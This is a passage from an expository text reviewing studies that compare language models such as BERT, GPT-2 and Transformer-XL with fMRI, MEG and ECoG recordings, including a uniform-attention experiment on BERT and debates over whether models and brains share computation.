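The fMRI recordings were already five years old and came from *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions* (2014). Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues had scanned nine people reading chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and discarded one person's data because of artefacts they couldn't remove. Everyone had read the books or seen the films, and the researchers reminded them of the plot so far, so they knew a good deal about the characters that wasn't in the few words of text a model received. The three people in the MEG recordings read the same chapter at the same pace, two words a second.

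The dataset is still in use. Aw and Toneva chose it because the story has characters, emotions and relationships, and because few public datasets have as many brain images per person.

All four models date from 2018 or early 2019 and are tiny by current standards:

- **ELMo** has two layers of a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. It does this in both directions.
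- **BERT** has 12 layers and computes 768 numbers per token at each. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another.
- **USE** (Universal Sentence Encoder) produces a single list of 512 numbers for a word or a whole passage. The version in this experiment averages the words and processes the average further.
- **Transformer-XL** has 19 layers of 1,024 numbers. It resembles BERT in using attention, but also carries information over from earlier segments of the text, so that it can use a longer context.

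For each word in the chapter, Toneva and Wehbe gave a model only the most recent *k* words, and they varied *k*. A reviewer of their paper worried that these windows often begin in the middle of a sentence, but developers train many such models on whole sentences. The unnatural input could cause some of the differences between context lengths.

### The two groups of brain regions

Toneva and Wehbe interpreted the results using the two groups of brain regions described earlier. Group 1 processes both single words and longer stretches of language, while group 2 processes only longer stretches. Group 2 also includes three areas of the frontal lobe.

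The experiment behind this division does not firmly support it. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues played people a seven-minute story, both intact and shuffled. They stated that they had not designed the study to find an area for words or an area for sentences, and they saw gradual transitions between regions. They also listed the inferior frontal gyrus among the areas that follow whole paragraphs and stories, whereas Toneva and Wehbe put it in group 1.

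Another problem with Group 2 is that, according to *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, the areas that needed intact paragraphs resemble either the default mode network, which lies outside the language network, or a network for thinking about other people. If a model's representations predict activity there, they may contain information about what the characters think and feel, which is not quite the same as information about how words combine.

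However, Lerner and colleagues found that activity in these areas varied just as much during the shuffled versions, though it was no longer consistent from one listener to the next. So the areas were still active when the story made no sense.

### The 20-scan matching test

Nobody read the chapter twice, so Toneva and Wehbe couldn't average repeated recordings to reduce the noise. Instead, they applied the matching test to 20 consecutive scans at a time, which cover 40 seconds and 80 words. The wrong option was the prediction for another 20 scans chosen at random. To score a voxel, they also used the activity of its near neighbours on the folded surface of the cortex. Accuracy would be close to chance, 50 percent, with a single scan, and it levels off after about 15 scans. The two-choice format goes back to Mitchell's 2008 study of nouns. Karamolegkou and colleagues explain that the sample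 in that study was so small that the researchers held out only two items at a time. On the Harry Potter data, Wehbe and colleagues had reached 74 percent accuracy by combining brain data from all eight readers and describing each word with 195 features, including its length, its part of speech and which character it mentioned.

With tens of thousands of voxels, many will score above 50 percent by luck. Toneva and Wehbe assumed that lucky and unlucky scores are equally common, so the voxels well below 50 percent give an estimate of how many of those well above it are flukes. For a margin δ, the estimated share of flukes is

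(1 + number of voxels at or below 0.5 − δ) / (number of voxels at or above 0.5 + δ)

They widened the margin in small steps until this share fell to 5 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 voxels score 0.44 or less and 2,000 score 0.56 or more. The share is then 61/2,000, or about 3 percent, and all 2,000 count as well predicted.

This is a sensible way to find voxels with a real signal, but it's a lenient test of what the signal is. Two 80-word passages can differ in many ways. If one is mostly dialogue and the other is a flying lesson, a representation that captures only the rough topic could tell them apart. So high accuracy doesn't show that the model's numbers follow the brain word by word. Another reviewer of Toneva and Wehbe's paper pointed out that it had no baseline, such as predicting brain activity from earlier brain activity without the text.

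### Context, layers and regions

The MEG check on ELMo's word embeddings, described in the previous section, gave researchers some reason to trust the method on questions whose answers they didn't already know.

Toneva and Wehbe then used fMRI to compare two representations from each model: the embedding of the latest word, and a representation of the latest ten words from a middle layer. The embeddings from all four models predicted activity in the temporal part of group 1, on both sides of the brain, and to some extent in the inferior frontal gyrus. The ten-word representations from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted activity in nearly all the same places, and also in parts of group 2. They concluded that these ten-word representations probably contain both the recent words and the longer context, and suggested that a model trained to predict a word at a particular position needs both.

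USE's ten-word representation, by contrast, predicted little of group 1 and a much smaller part of group 2 than the other models' representations did. Toneva and Wehbe attributed the group 1 result to USE representing a whole passage with no separate place for the latest word, and the group 2 result to its crude averaging of words. Both explanations follow from how USE works, so an engineer could have guessed the result. It's still a useful check, because we couldn't learn anything about a model from a method that gave every model the same map.

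The regression blurs the contrast between one word and ten because it uses the four preceding scans. Even with single-word embeddings, it receives the average embeddings of 16 words, and with ten-word representations it can draw on 25. The single-word embeddings therefore lack the combination of words more than the words themselves. Ten words is also a short context. In the story that Lerner and colleagues used, a sentence had about nine words and a paragraph about 55, and the precuneus responded consistently only to whole paragraphs. If a ten-word representation predicts the precuneus, it must do so with something other than a paragraph of context, perhaps the topic.

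Later evidence also suggests that context helps less than these maps imply. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* compared a multilingual version of BERT with FastText, which gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears. Across three languages, FastText predicted brain activity at least as well overall, though context still added some predictive power, but only in some cases.

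Next, Toneva and Wehbe varied both the layer and the context length in the three models with several layers. With more than 15 words of context, the middle layers predicted brain activity best. The deepest layers' predictions improved sharply as the context grew to about ten words, then got worse.

ELMo has only two layers, so "middle" doesn't mean much for it. For BERT, the finding fits earlier work that used no brain data. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Liu and colleagues which found that the middle layers of such models were the most useful for other language tasks. Brain recordings thus led to the same layers as ordinary tests, which is encouraging for the method but wasn't new information about the models. The pattern may also be less reliable than it looked, since later researchers found that the ranking of layers can reverse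 depending on how they choose the test data.

Transformer-XL was the only model whose predictions kept improving as the context grew. Its developers had built it to use long contexts, and Toneva and Wehbe took the result as a sign that the design had worked. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found a related effect in Mamba, which also carries information forward from earlier text. As Mamba's context increased from one word to 1,000, the order of its layers corresponded more closely to the timing of brain responses.

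The more informative result was that BERT's first layer differed from the first layers of the other two models. When Toneva and Wehbe subtracted its score from the scores of the later layers, the remaining pattern looked much like Transformer-XL's. They proposed that BERT's first layer combines word embeddings in a way that limits how much of the longer context it keeps. The brain data had led to a new and specific hypothesis about a widely used model.

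### Replacing learned attention with a plain average

BERT mixes information between words through *attention*. In each layer, every token gets a weight for every token in the passage, and the layer adds up their lists of numbers in proportion to those weights. If token *i* gives token *j* a relevance score *s*ᵢⱼ, the weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. BERT computes the scores from two tables of numbers that it learned in training, and a third table transforms the lists before the layer adds them up. It does all this 12 times in parallel in each layer, in 12 *attention heads* with different tables.

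Toneva and Wehbe switched off learned attention in one layer of BERT at a time, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They filled the first two tables with zeros, which makes every score zero. Since exp(0) is 1, each token in a passage of *L* tokens then gets the same weight, 1/*L*. They also replaced the third table with one that leaves its input unchanged, so the layer takes a plain average of the output of the layer below. In an invented example, three tokens have first entries of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and learned weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Learned attention gives 0.69, and uniform attention gives 0.40.

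Toneva and Wehbe expected uniform attention to make the model's layers worse at predicting brain activity. This happened in the deep layers, except the output layer, and the decline was largest in layer 11. But the shallow layers, from 1 to 6, predicted brain activity better with uniform attention for contexts of up to 25 words.

They didn't establish why it happened. Their hypothesis about the first layer would partly explain it, because a plain average keeps something of every word in the window. This is more plausible given that Kovaleva and colleagues found that many of BERT's attention heads mostly attend to neighbouring words or the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, and that the early layers favour the beginning marker. Spreading the attention evenly would bring in more of the actual words.

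Another possibility is that a plain average resembles what the scanner records. The slow blood signal blends the responses to many words, and 25 words take about 12 seconds to read, not much longer than the response to a single word lasts. In that case, uniform attention would improve the match with fMRI without bringing BERT any closer to how people process language. Repeating the experiment with MEG, which doesn't blend words in this way, would help distinguish the two explanations.

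Work on untrained models gives some support to both. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes a later experiment on why even an untrained GPT-2 XL partly matches brain activity. The main causes were how it splits text into tokens and its many attention heads. An untrained model has not learned which words to favour, so a simple mixture of words seems to predict a fair amount of brain activity.

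### Thirteen tests of grammar

If uniform attention made BERT's shallow layers more like the brain, it might also have made BERT better at language. To test this, Toneva and Wehbe used 13 sets of sentences written by Marvin and Linzen and the procedure from Goldberg's *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*. BERT receives a sentence with one word hidden and scores two candidates for the missing word. For "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", it is correct if it scores "is" higher than "are". Ten of the sets test whether a verb agrees with its subject, and three test reflexive pronouns, such as "himself" and "themselves". The tests require no further training, so the researchers could use them on BERT just as it was when they compared it with the brain.

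The paper's headline result is that the altered models did significantly better than the original on 8 of the 13 tests and equally well on 4 of the other 5. The main comparison includes three altered models, with uniform attention in layer 1, layer 2 or layer 6, and a test counts as a win if the best of the three beats the original. Of the eight significant wins, two came from the layer 1 change, two from layer 2 and four from layer 6.

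This way of counting favours the altered models. If all four versions of BERT were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of three would still come out ahead of the fourth on three tests out of four. The significance tests rule out pure chance for the eight wins, but they don't make the wins belong to one model. The published accuracies, which include layers 3 to 5 in a supplement, allow a fairer comparison of each altered model with the original:

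| Layer with uniform attention | Tests with higher accuracy | Lower | Equal | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | – | – | – | 0.885 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.852 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0.850 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.888 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0.862 |

These counts come from accuracies rounded to two decimals, and many of the differences are only 0.01. Layer 6 is the only layer whose change raises the average accuracy, by 0.3 percentage points. That gain depends on weighting every test equally, though one has 120 sentences and another 22,400. If every sentence is weighted equally instead, changing layer 1, 2 or 6 moves the overall accuracy by half a point or less, and changing layer 6 lowers it slightly.

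Some of the losses were about as large as the gains. With uniform attention in layer 2, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.93 when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, but fell from 0.79 to 0.72 for verbs inside a relative clause without "that", as in "the game the guard hates".

Toneva and Wehbe included layer 11 as a contrast, since uniform attention there harmed brain prediction the most. The altered model also did worse than the original on 11 of the 13 grammar tests. They took this to mean that the pattern also holds in the other direction, with changes that hurt brain alignment also hurting grammar. Layers 4 and 5 don't fit this pattern. They are in the shallow half of BERT, where uniform attention improved brain prediction, but changing either one lowered the average on the grammar tests more than changing layer 11 did. Toneva and Wehbe described the results for layers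 3 to 5 as similar to the others, but their own numbers don't seem to support this.

The two measurements also concern different parts of the network. The researchers measured brain alignment at the layer they had altered, but the grammar score depends on BERT's final output, after every later layer has processed the altered numbers. Altering a layer can make it predict brain activity better while making its output less useful to the layers above it. This may have happened with layers 4 and 5.

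It's also doubtful that small changes in scores on these tests measure understanding. Goldberg ran the tests on BERT and on a version with about three times as many parameters. The smaller model scored higher on seven tests and lower on four, but few people would conclude that it understands English better.

Goldberg also lists human scores from Marvin and Linzen's original work, and BERT already matched or beat them on several tests. On six of the eight tests that Toneva and Wehbe count as wins, the alteration took BERT further from the human score, so a better score here clearly isn't always a more human one. For example, people got 0.78 on verbs inside a relative clause with "that", the original BERT got 0.95, and BERT with uniform attention in layer 1 got 0.97. The exact gaps are unreliable because the human and machine tests differed somewhat.

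Reviewers of Toneva and Wehbe's paper raised some of these problems at the time. One doubted that the altered models were clearly different from the original, and said the researchers could have found the same change to BERT using another signal, such as performance on a grammar task. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but questioned whether they had improved BERT at all, since the grammar tests were "more like a probe task than a practical application", and suggested using the standard tasks that BERT's developers had used to evaluate it.

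Kovaleva and colleagues had by then done something close to that without brain recordings. They took versions of BERT that had been trained further on particular tasks, and disabled one head or one whole layer at a time by making its attention uniform. In every task, disabling some heads raised the score. The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, came from disabling the first layer in a task about whether one sentence follows logically from another. In two other tasks, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points. The finding that BERT can do without some of its learned attention is therefore well supported, and it told researchers something new about the model.

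Toneva and Wehbe altered a network that was already trained, so the layers above the change received inputs unlike any in their training. The sceptical reviewer called this "somewhat of a hack" and wanted to see BERT retrained with the new design. Later work has tested the link between brain alignment and ability more directly. For example, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) used the same Harry Potter recordings to train versions of BERT that match the brain less well.

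## From a good match to shared computation

Toneva and Wehbe used brain recordings to find out what information a layer contains. Other researchers have drawn a bolder conclusion from the same kind of result: language models predict brain activity well because they process language in much the same way as the brain. It helps to separate three claims here, each stronger than the last:

- *Shared information*: a layer's representations and a region's activity contain some of the same information about the text.
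- *Similar representation*: the layer and the region also arrange this information alike, so that two sentences with similar representations in the layer produce similar activity in the region.
- *Shared computation*: the model and the brain arrive at the information through similar steps, or acquired their language abilities by pursuing the same goal, such as predicting the next word.

To interpret a model's layer, researchers only need to know that it shares information with a brain region and what that region processes. If the two also shared a computation, findings about how the region works would be evidence about how the layer works, not just about what information it contains.

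A good regression score doesn't establish that a model and the brain represent sentences similarly. In an invented example, one model describes each sentence with two numbers, one for how concrete it is and one for whether it is about the past. Another model stores the same numbers but multiplies the first by ten. Apart from the effect of the ridge penalty, a regression predicts brain activity equally well from either model, because making the first weight ten times smaller cancels the multiplication. The same goes for any reversible linear recoding x′ = Mx, where *M* is a table of numbers, since the weights w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w give w′ · x′ = w · x. But multiplying the first number by ten changes the relative distances between sentences. If sentences A, B and C have the values (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in the first model, A is equally far from B and C there, but ten times further from C than from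 B in the second model.

Representational similarity analysis would detect this difference, because it compares the distances without fitting any weights. Yet even two systems with identical distances may have produced them in different ways. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other is digital. Opening the digital clock reveals nothing about how the clockwork turns. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*.

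### The case for shared computation

The main evidence comes from comparing many models at once. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models, from simple word embeddings to *transformers*, the attention-based networks that include BERT and GPT-2. They measured how well each model predicted fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, ECoG recordings of people reading sentences, and fMRI recordings of people listening to five-minute stories. They also tested how well each model predicted the time 180 people took to read each word of a text.

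The largest version of GPT-2 reached close to 100 percent of the noise ceiling in both reading datasets and 32 percent in the stories. The ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A perfect score on the passages means a correlation of about 0.32 with the recordings, which explains roughly a tenth of their variance. A later reanalysis of the same recordings casts doubt on how much of the match concerns language.

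The argument for shared computation depends more on how these scores varied between models than on how high they were. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44) and predicted reading times better (0.67). Brain scores did not correlate with performance on GLUE, a collection of other language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is itself "optimized for predictive processing". This fits *predictive coding*, a popular theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive next and corrects itself when it is wrong.

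This is better evidence than a single high score, because a rival explanation must also explain why next-word prediction correlated with brain scores and the GLUE tasks did not. The high scores also held up under representational similarity analysis, which gives some support to similar representation. But a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation between models unexplained. The 43 models also differed in design, size and training data. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged that separating these influences would mean retraining many models from scratch, which they considered too expensive.

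Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, also found that models that were better at predicting words matched the brain better, this time with far more people. They recorded 102 people for two hours each, using both fMRI and MEG, while the participants read 400 separate sentences.

A second kind of evidence comes from brain activity just before a person hears a word. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, used ECoG recordings of people listening to a story. They could predict a language model's representation of a word better than chance from the brain activity that preceded it, even after removing simple information about word meanings and common word pairs. A natural interpretation is that the brain had predicted the word before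 the person heard it. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, reported a related result from fMRI scans of 304 listeners, in which adding representations of upcoming words improved the prediction of brain activity.

These results mostly concern whether the brain and language models share a goal. Evidence that they also share steps would have to involve the order in which things happen. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) compares the layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 with electrical activity in Broca's area, a language area in the frontal lobe, and reports that deeper layers correspond to later activity. This is the most direct support for shared computation so far, but any two systems that start with single words and gradually add context will line up to some extent, even if they add it through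 different mechanisms.

### Scale and convergence

If models match the brain because they are good at language, larger models should match it better. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores for their three listeners rose by about 15 percent as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, then levelled off above 30 billion parameters. The researchers attributed the levelling off to the regression rather than the models, because beyond that size the regression's inputs outnumber the brain images.

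Larger models might match the brain better because all capable systems end up representing the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed this for artificial networks and called it the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Text, images and sounds are partial records of the same world, so networks that model any of them well should come to represent the structure behind them. Each additional task also rules out some ways of representing that world, so good networks have fewer ways to differ. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the brain. If capable models approach one representation of reality, and the brain has such a representation too, whatever makes the models converge should also bring them closer to the brain.

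They checked this against 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that larger and more capable models do tend to match the brain better. But they also describe a study in which Lin and colleagues compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same size and design, and measured only what training added to the match. The advantage of larger models then shrank or even reversed. Larger models have longer lists of numbers for the regression to use, so part of the benefit of scale may have nothing to do with what the models have learned. This doesn't contradict the plateau that Antonello and colleagues found, because longer lists can raise the score when there are plenty of brain images and lower it when there are too few. A higher brain score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more similar to the brain.

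If capable models converge toward the same representation, the case for using the brain as a reference would be much stronger. The brain would be an independent example of that representation, so a match would not depend on the quirks of one model's design. Researchers could expect an untested model to resemble the brain, and they would have a reason to believe that the two share information and also represent it in similar ways.

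If all capable systems converge on similar representations, the brain is less special as a reference, because another language model would also do and is much easier to study. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may resemble human brains because they have learned to imitate what brains produce, and not because there is only one good way to represent the world. In that case, the resemblance might not extend to systems that learn from something other than human text.

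Convergence on a representation would not establish shared computation either, since different mechanisms can arrive at the same result. *Brain-AI convergence* goes further and describes it as likely that the brain and AI "independently converged" on next-word prediction as a strategy. This claim about goals needs separate evidence.

### Which way the inference runs

Guest and Martin object to the reasoning behind such claims, whatever the data. Let *P* stand for "the model's representations predict brain activity" and *Q* for "the model does what the brain does". They consider three forms of argument:

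| | Premises | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If P, then Q. P. | Q | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | If Q, then P. P. | Q | No |
| Modus tollens | If Q, then P. Not P. | Not Q | Yes |

In their view, researchers often write as if they were using modus ponens: if a model predicts brain activity, it does what the brain does; this model predicts brain activity; so it does what the brain does. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, because a model can predict brain activity without doing what the brain does. Scientists do have reason to accept the converse, that a model that did what the brain does would predict its activity. But given that premise, a good match doesn't prove that the model does what the brain does, just as two clocks that show the same time need not have the same mechanism. A failure to match, however, would count against the model.

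Guest and Martin also argue that researchers don't really believe "if P, then Q", because they refuse to apply it when it is inconvenient. Some image-recognition networks match people's judgements on ordinary photographs but mistake a panda for a gibbon after pixel changes that people can't see. Such a network clearly doesn't do what people do. If a match guaranteed that it did, researchers would have to conclude that there had never been a match. Instead, they usually try to improve the network.

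Antonello and colleagues put the premise in print, writing that if an encoding model can accurately predict brain responses to a range of new material, "then that model must use similar representations to the brain". This claim is about similar representations, not shared computation, but it is still too strong. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* contains what looks like a counterexample. In a multilingual version of BERT, layers that were further apart had less similar representations, yet most pairs of layers predicted most of the 416 brain regions about equally well. Layers with different representations can't all represent language as the brain does, so equally good prediction doesn't show equal similarity to the brain.

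The obvious reply is that science rarely offers proof. A theory implies an observation, somebody makes the observation, and confidence in the theory rises. Guest and Martin accept part of this. They don't recommend judging scientific evidence by the rules of deduction, and they approve of careful wording, such as that a model "may" provide a good analogue of the human system. Treated as evidence and not as proof, a match changes the odds of shared computation as follows:

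odds after = odds before × P(match | shared) / P(match | not shared)

The important number is the last one, the probability that a model that does *not* compute like the brain would match it anyway. If that probability is high, the match is very weak evidence that the model and the brain share a computation.

*Does the brain represent words?* (Gauthier and Ivanova, 2018) gives a rough idea of how high it is. The study used fMRI recordings of people reading 384 sentences and ran the regression backwards, predicting each network's representation of a sentence from the brain's response to it. The six networks were trained for very different tasks, including translating English into French, matching captions to images, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether a film review is positive. The study also included simple word embeddings as a baseline. The regressions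 beat chance for every network except the film-review one. The readers were not translating into French or looking for matching images, so predicting a network's representations from brain activity doesn't show that the brain is doing that network's task.

If we assume that a network with the wrong task has a five in six chance of matching anyway, and that one with the right task always matches, the likelihood ratio is 1 / (5/6), or 1.2. A match would then raise someone's confidence in shared computation from 20 percent to 23 percent.

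That calculation is harsh, because beating chance is a very low bar. For each prediction, Gauthier and Ivanova ranked all 384 sentences by how well they fitted it. The right sentence would rank about 192nd by chance, and it ranked about 100th with the best networks. The networks also differed somewhat in how well they matched. The three best were designed to produce sentence representations useful for many tasks, while the translation, caption and film-review networks did worse. However, none of the three best did significantly better than the word embeddings. Ranking many models, as Schrimpf and colleagues did, is a more demanding test than beating chance. But the ranking in this experiment suggests that general usefulness matters more than any particular goal.

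### Prediction or useful features

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) developed that suggestion into a rival explanation. To predict the next word, a model has to keep track of many features of the text, such as its grammar, its topic and who "she" refers to. These features are useful for nearly any language task, so the brain presumably needs them too. On this account, next-word prediction is just one good way to discover them, and a model trained on it can match the brain even if the brain's own goal is different.

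The researchers collected 97 representations from a range of networks, including word embeddings, language models, translation models and networks that label parts of speech. They measured how well each representation predicted fMRI responses in five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. To measure how generally useful each representation was, they trained a small network to compress ordinary word embeddings into 20 numbers, keeping whatever helped to predict that representation. They then tested how well those 20 numbers predicted each of the other representations. A representation scored highly if its 20 numbers predicted the others better than the numbers from other representations did. Limiting every representation to 20 numbers kept longer ones from scoring higher just because of their size.

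| What they measured for each representation | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| How well it predicts the next word | 0.85 |
| How well it transfers to the other representations | 0.86 |
| How well it transfers to a model that translates English into German | 0.78 |

The first row confirms the relationship that Schrimpf and colleagues found, and the correlation in the second row is just as strong. The third row is a deliberately absurd comparison, which shows that these correlations don't establish the brain's goal. If a correlation with next-word prediction showed that the brain's goal is to predict words, then a correlation with German translation would show that its goal is to translate into German, but none of the five listeners spoke German fluently.

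The GLUE result is the best evidence against general usefulness as the explanation for the match, because models that did better on GLUE did not have higher brain scores. The two teams measured usefulness differently, one by accuracy on particular tasks and the other by how well representations predict each other, which may explain why their results differ. Their views are also closer than they seem. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that next-word prediction produces unusually general representations because it requires sensitivity to so many regularities in language.

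Antonello and Huth also looked inside a single model. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers. Its representations become steadily better at predicting the next word towards the output, but brain scores peak between 60 and 80 percent of the way through and then fall sharply. The last layer might still predict something in the brain that the best layer, the ninth, misses. They tested this by *variance partitioning*, which separates what two sets of features predict together from what only one of them predicts:

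unique to layer 12 = R²(layers 9 and 12) − R²(layer 9)

Here R² is the share of a voxel's variance that the regression predicts in new recordings. If some part of the brain represented forecasts like those at the model's output, the difference should be positive there. Layer 12 made no significant unique contribution anywhere in the cortex. On average the difference was slightly negative, because the additional inputs added nothing new and made the regression a little worse.

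Defenders of predictive coding could answer in several ways. The brain may predict ideas rather than exact words, so a middle layer could match its predictions better. Prediction may be how the brain *learned* language, even if no region contains a forecast of the next word. Or fMRI may be too coarse to detect the forecasts. Antonello and Huth find the first two answers plausible but too vague, since it isn't clear what measurement would count against them. They stress that their results are not evidence against predictive coding, which has other support. They claim only that studies predicting brain activity from language models don't currently add to that support. The same seems true of other claims that the brain and a model share a goal. In *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, Jain, Vo, Wehbe and colleagues (2024) reached much the same view.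 Models trained for different purposes can end up with similar representations, so they consider it shaky to infer a brain region's purpose from the model that best predicts its activity.

General usefulness alone doesn't account for the timing of the evidence from brain activity before a word, but the relationship between neighbouring words might. When someone has just heard "peanut", their brain activity reflects that word, and anyone who could read it from the recording would have a good chance of guessing "butter". A regression can do the same without the brain having predicted anything. Goldstein and colleagues removed information about common word pairs, which deals with this example but not with all the longer-range connections in a story. In 2026 Schönmann and colleagues concluded that dependencies between words can explain the results. In a commentary on their study, *Does the brain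 really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) agreed that the apparent encoding of future words may come from the structure of language itself.

### Two tests of the next-word explanation

Correlations across models can't settle this dispute, because models that predict words better tend to be better at other things too. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, altered the models instead. They used the Harry Potter fMRI recordings and made two changes to three small versions of GPT-2.

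One was to scramble the order of the words in each 20-word passage before giving it to the model. This leaves information about individual words intact, but harms both next-word prediction and any information that depends on how words combine. The other was to train the model further on part of the Harry Potter chapter, which improved its next-word prediction and its brain alignment on the rest of the chapter. They stopped this extra training at a point where scrambling harmed the next-word prediction of the original and the further-trained model by about the same amount. Then they compared brain alignment:

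residual = (trained further − same, scrambled) − (original − same, scrambled)

If the four brain scores were 0.12, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.08 (invented numbers), the residual would be 0.05 − 0.02, or 0.03. Scrambling would have reduced brain alignment more in the further-trained model, although it reduced next-word prediction equally in both. Next-word prediction and individual words could not explain that difference, so the likely explanation would be information about combinations of words.

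Merlin and Toneva found a positive residual for all three models in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. The evidence is fairly weak. They had only eight readers, who varied a lot, and they said that statistical significance was hard to reach. The effect also shrank as the models grew. The subtraction assumes that brain alignment rises linearly with next-word prediction, but the correlation between the two was only 0.61 in their data. A simpler comparison in the same experiment may be more persuasive. The further-trained model predicted the next word better on scrambled text than the original model did on normal text, but it matched the brain less well.

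Merlin and Toneva note that they controlled only for how well the models predict words, not for the training task, which was next-word prediction for all of them. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that accurate prediction explains the whole match, but are consistent with the idea that learning to predict gives a model other features that the brain also has. López-Cardona and colleagues describe supporting evidence from Hosseini and colleagues. Models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further training made them better at predicting words without improving the match.

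The study in Mandarin, English and French tested the next-word explanation layer by layer. If prediction explains why some layers match the brain better than others, then a layer's brain score should follow its ability to predict words. For each layer of multilingual BERT, the researchers calculated *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log P(word | context)

A word to which the model assigns a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal rises as the word becomes less likely. Researchers hid one token at a time and applied BERT's output step to each layer in turn to measure how well that layer could predict the hidden token. Average surprisal fell steadily through the layers and dropped sharply at the last one, but brain scores did not follow this pattern.

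They also tested another explanation, which Cheng and Antonello had proposed. Middle layers may match the brain best because that is where a model builds its richest, most abstract representations. A measure of this richness is *intrinsic dimensionality*, roughly the number of independent ways in which the representations vary. A layer can produce 768 numbers per word and still vary in far fewer ways, just as points along a curved wire in a room vary in only one. The researchers estimated it by comparing each representation's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In its basic form, the estimate is

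d = N / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁)

where *N* is the number of representations and r₁ and r₂ are the two distances. In one dimension the second neighbour is usually much further away than the first, but in many dimensions the two distances are nearly equal, the logarithms are small and *d* comes out large. In BERT, intrinsic dimensionality peaked at layer 10, which didn't match the pattern of brain scores either.

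These negative results are useful but not decisive. BERT learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, not to predict the next word. Its output step learned to read only the last layer, so the surprisal of earlier layers may look worse than it should. The brain scores hardly differed between layers, and even the best-predicted brain networks averaged below 0.04. The researchers also describe the pattern confusingly. They call it U-shaped but refer to the "superior predictive performance" of the middle layers, which would make it an upside-down U.

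The same study gives more direct evidence on whether the model and the brain share steps. For each brain region, the researchers found the layer that predicted it best. If the model and the brain processed language in the same order, early layers should have best predicted sensory regions, and later layers should have best predicted regions that combine information over longer stretches, in every language. Within each language, the best layers were fairly stable when the researchers resampled the listeners. But the stability of a region's best layer in one language was almost completely uncorrelated with its stability in another, and the best layers showed no consistent progression from early to late. GPT-2 and the larger model Mistral showed no simple progression in English either.

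This may be consistent with the ordered layers in Broca's area, because the two studies measured different things. ECoG can follow the response to a single word within one area, whereas the three-language study looked for an order across the whole brain using fMRI, which blurs the responses to many words together. A model's layers may correspond to successive moments in one region but not to successive regions. So far, the evidence for shared steps comes only from recordings fast enough to detect them.

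### How far the logical objection reaches

The objection works against shared computation because "if the model predicts brain activity, it computes like the brain" is false. For shared information, the equivalent premise is true. A prediction *p* depends only on the layer's representation *x*, so it can't contain more information about the brain's activity *y* than *x* does:

I(x; y) ≥ I(p; y)

Here I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the prediction really correlates with recordings of new text, I(p; y) is above zero, and so is I(x; y). It follows by a sound use of modus ponens that the layer and the region share information. Similar representation is an intermediate case. A regression score doesn't establish it, but a close match between the two sets of distances would, at least at the level of detail the recordings capture.

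We can be confident that a model and the brain share information because that claim requires little of the model. Schrimpf and colleagues tested their models before any training, when all their internal settings were still random. Untrained GPT-2 reached about 51 percent of the noise ceiling on average. Random word representations with the same number of entries reached less than 15 percent, so the number of entries can't be the whole explanation. An untrained network can't do anything useful with language, yet a regression can use much of the information in its representations to predict brain responses.

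As with probing, a good prediction doesn't show that the model uses the information. Gauthier and Ivanova make the same point about the brain. Following several philosophers, they argue that calling something a representation means little without saying which mechanisms produce it and which rely on it.

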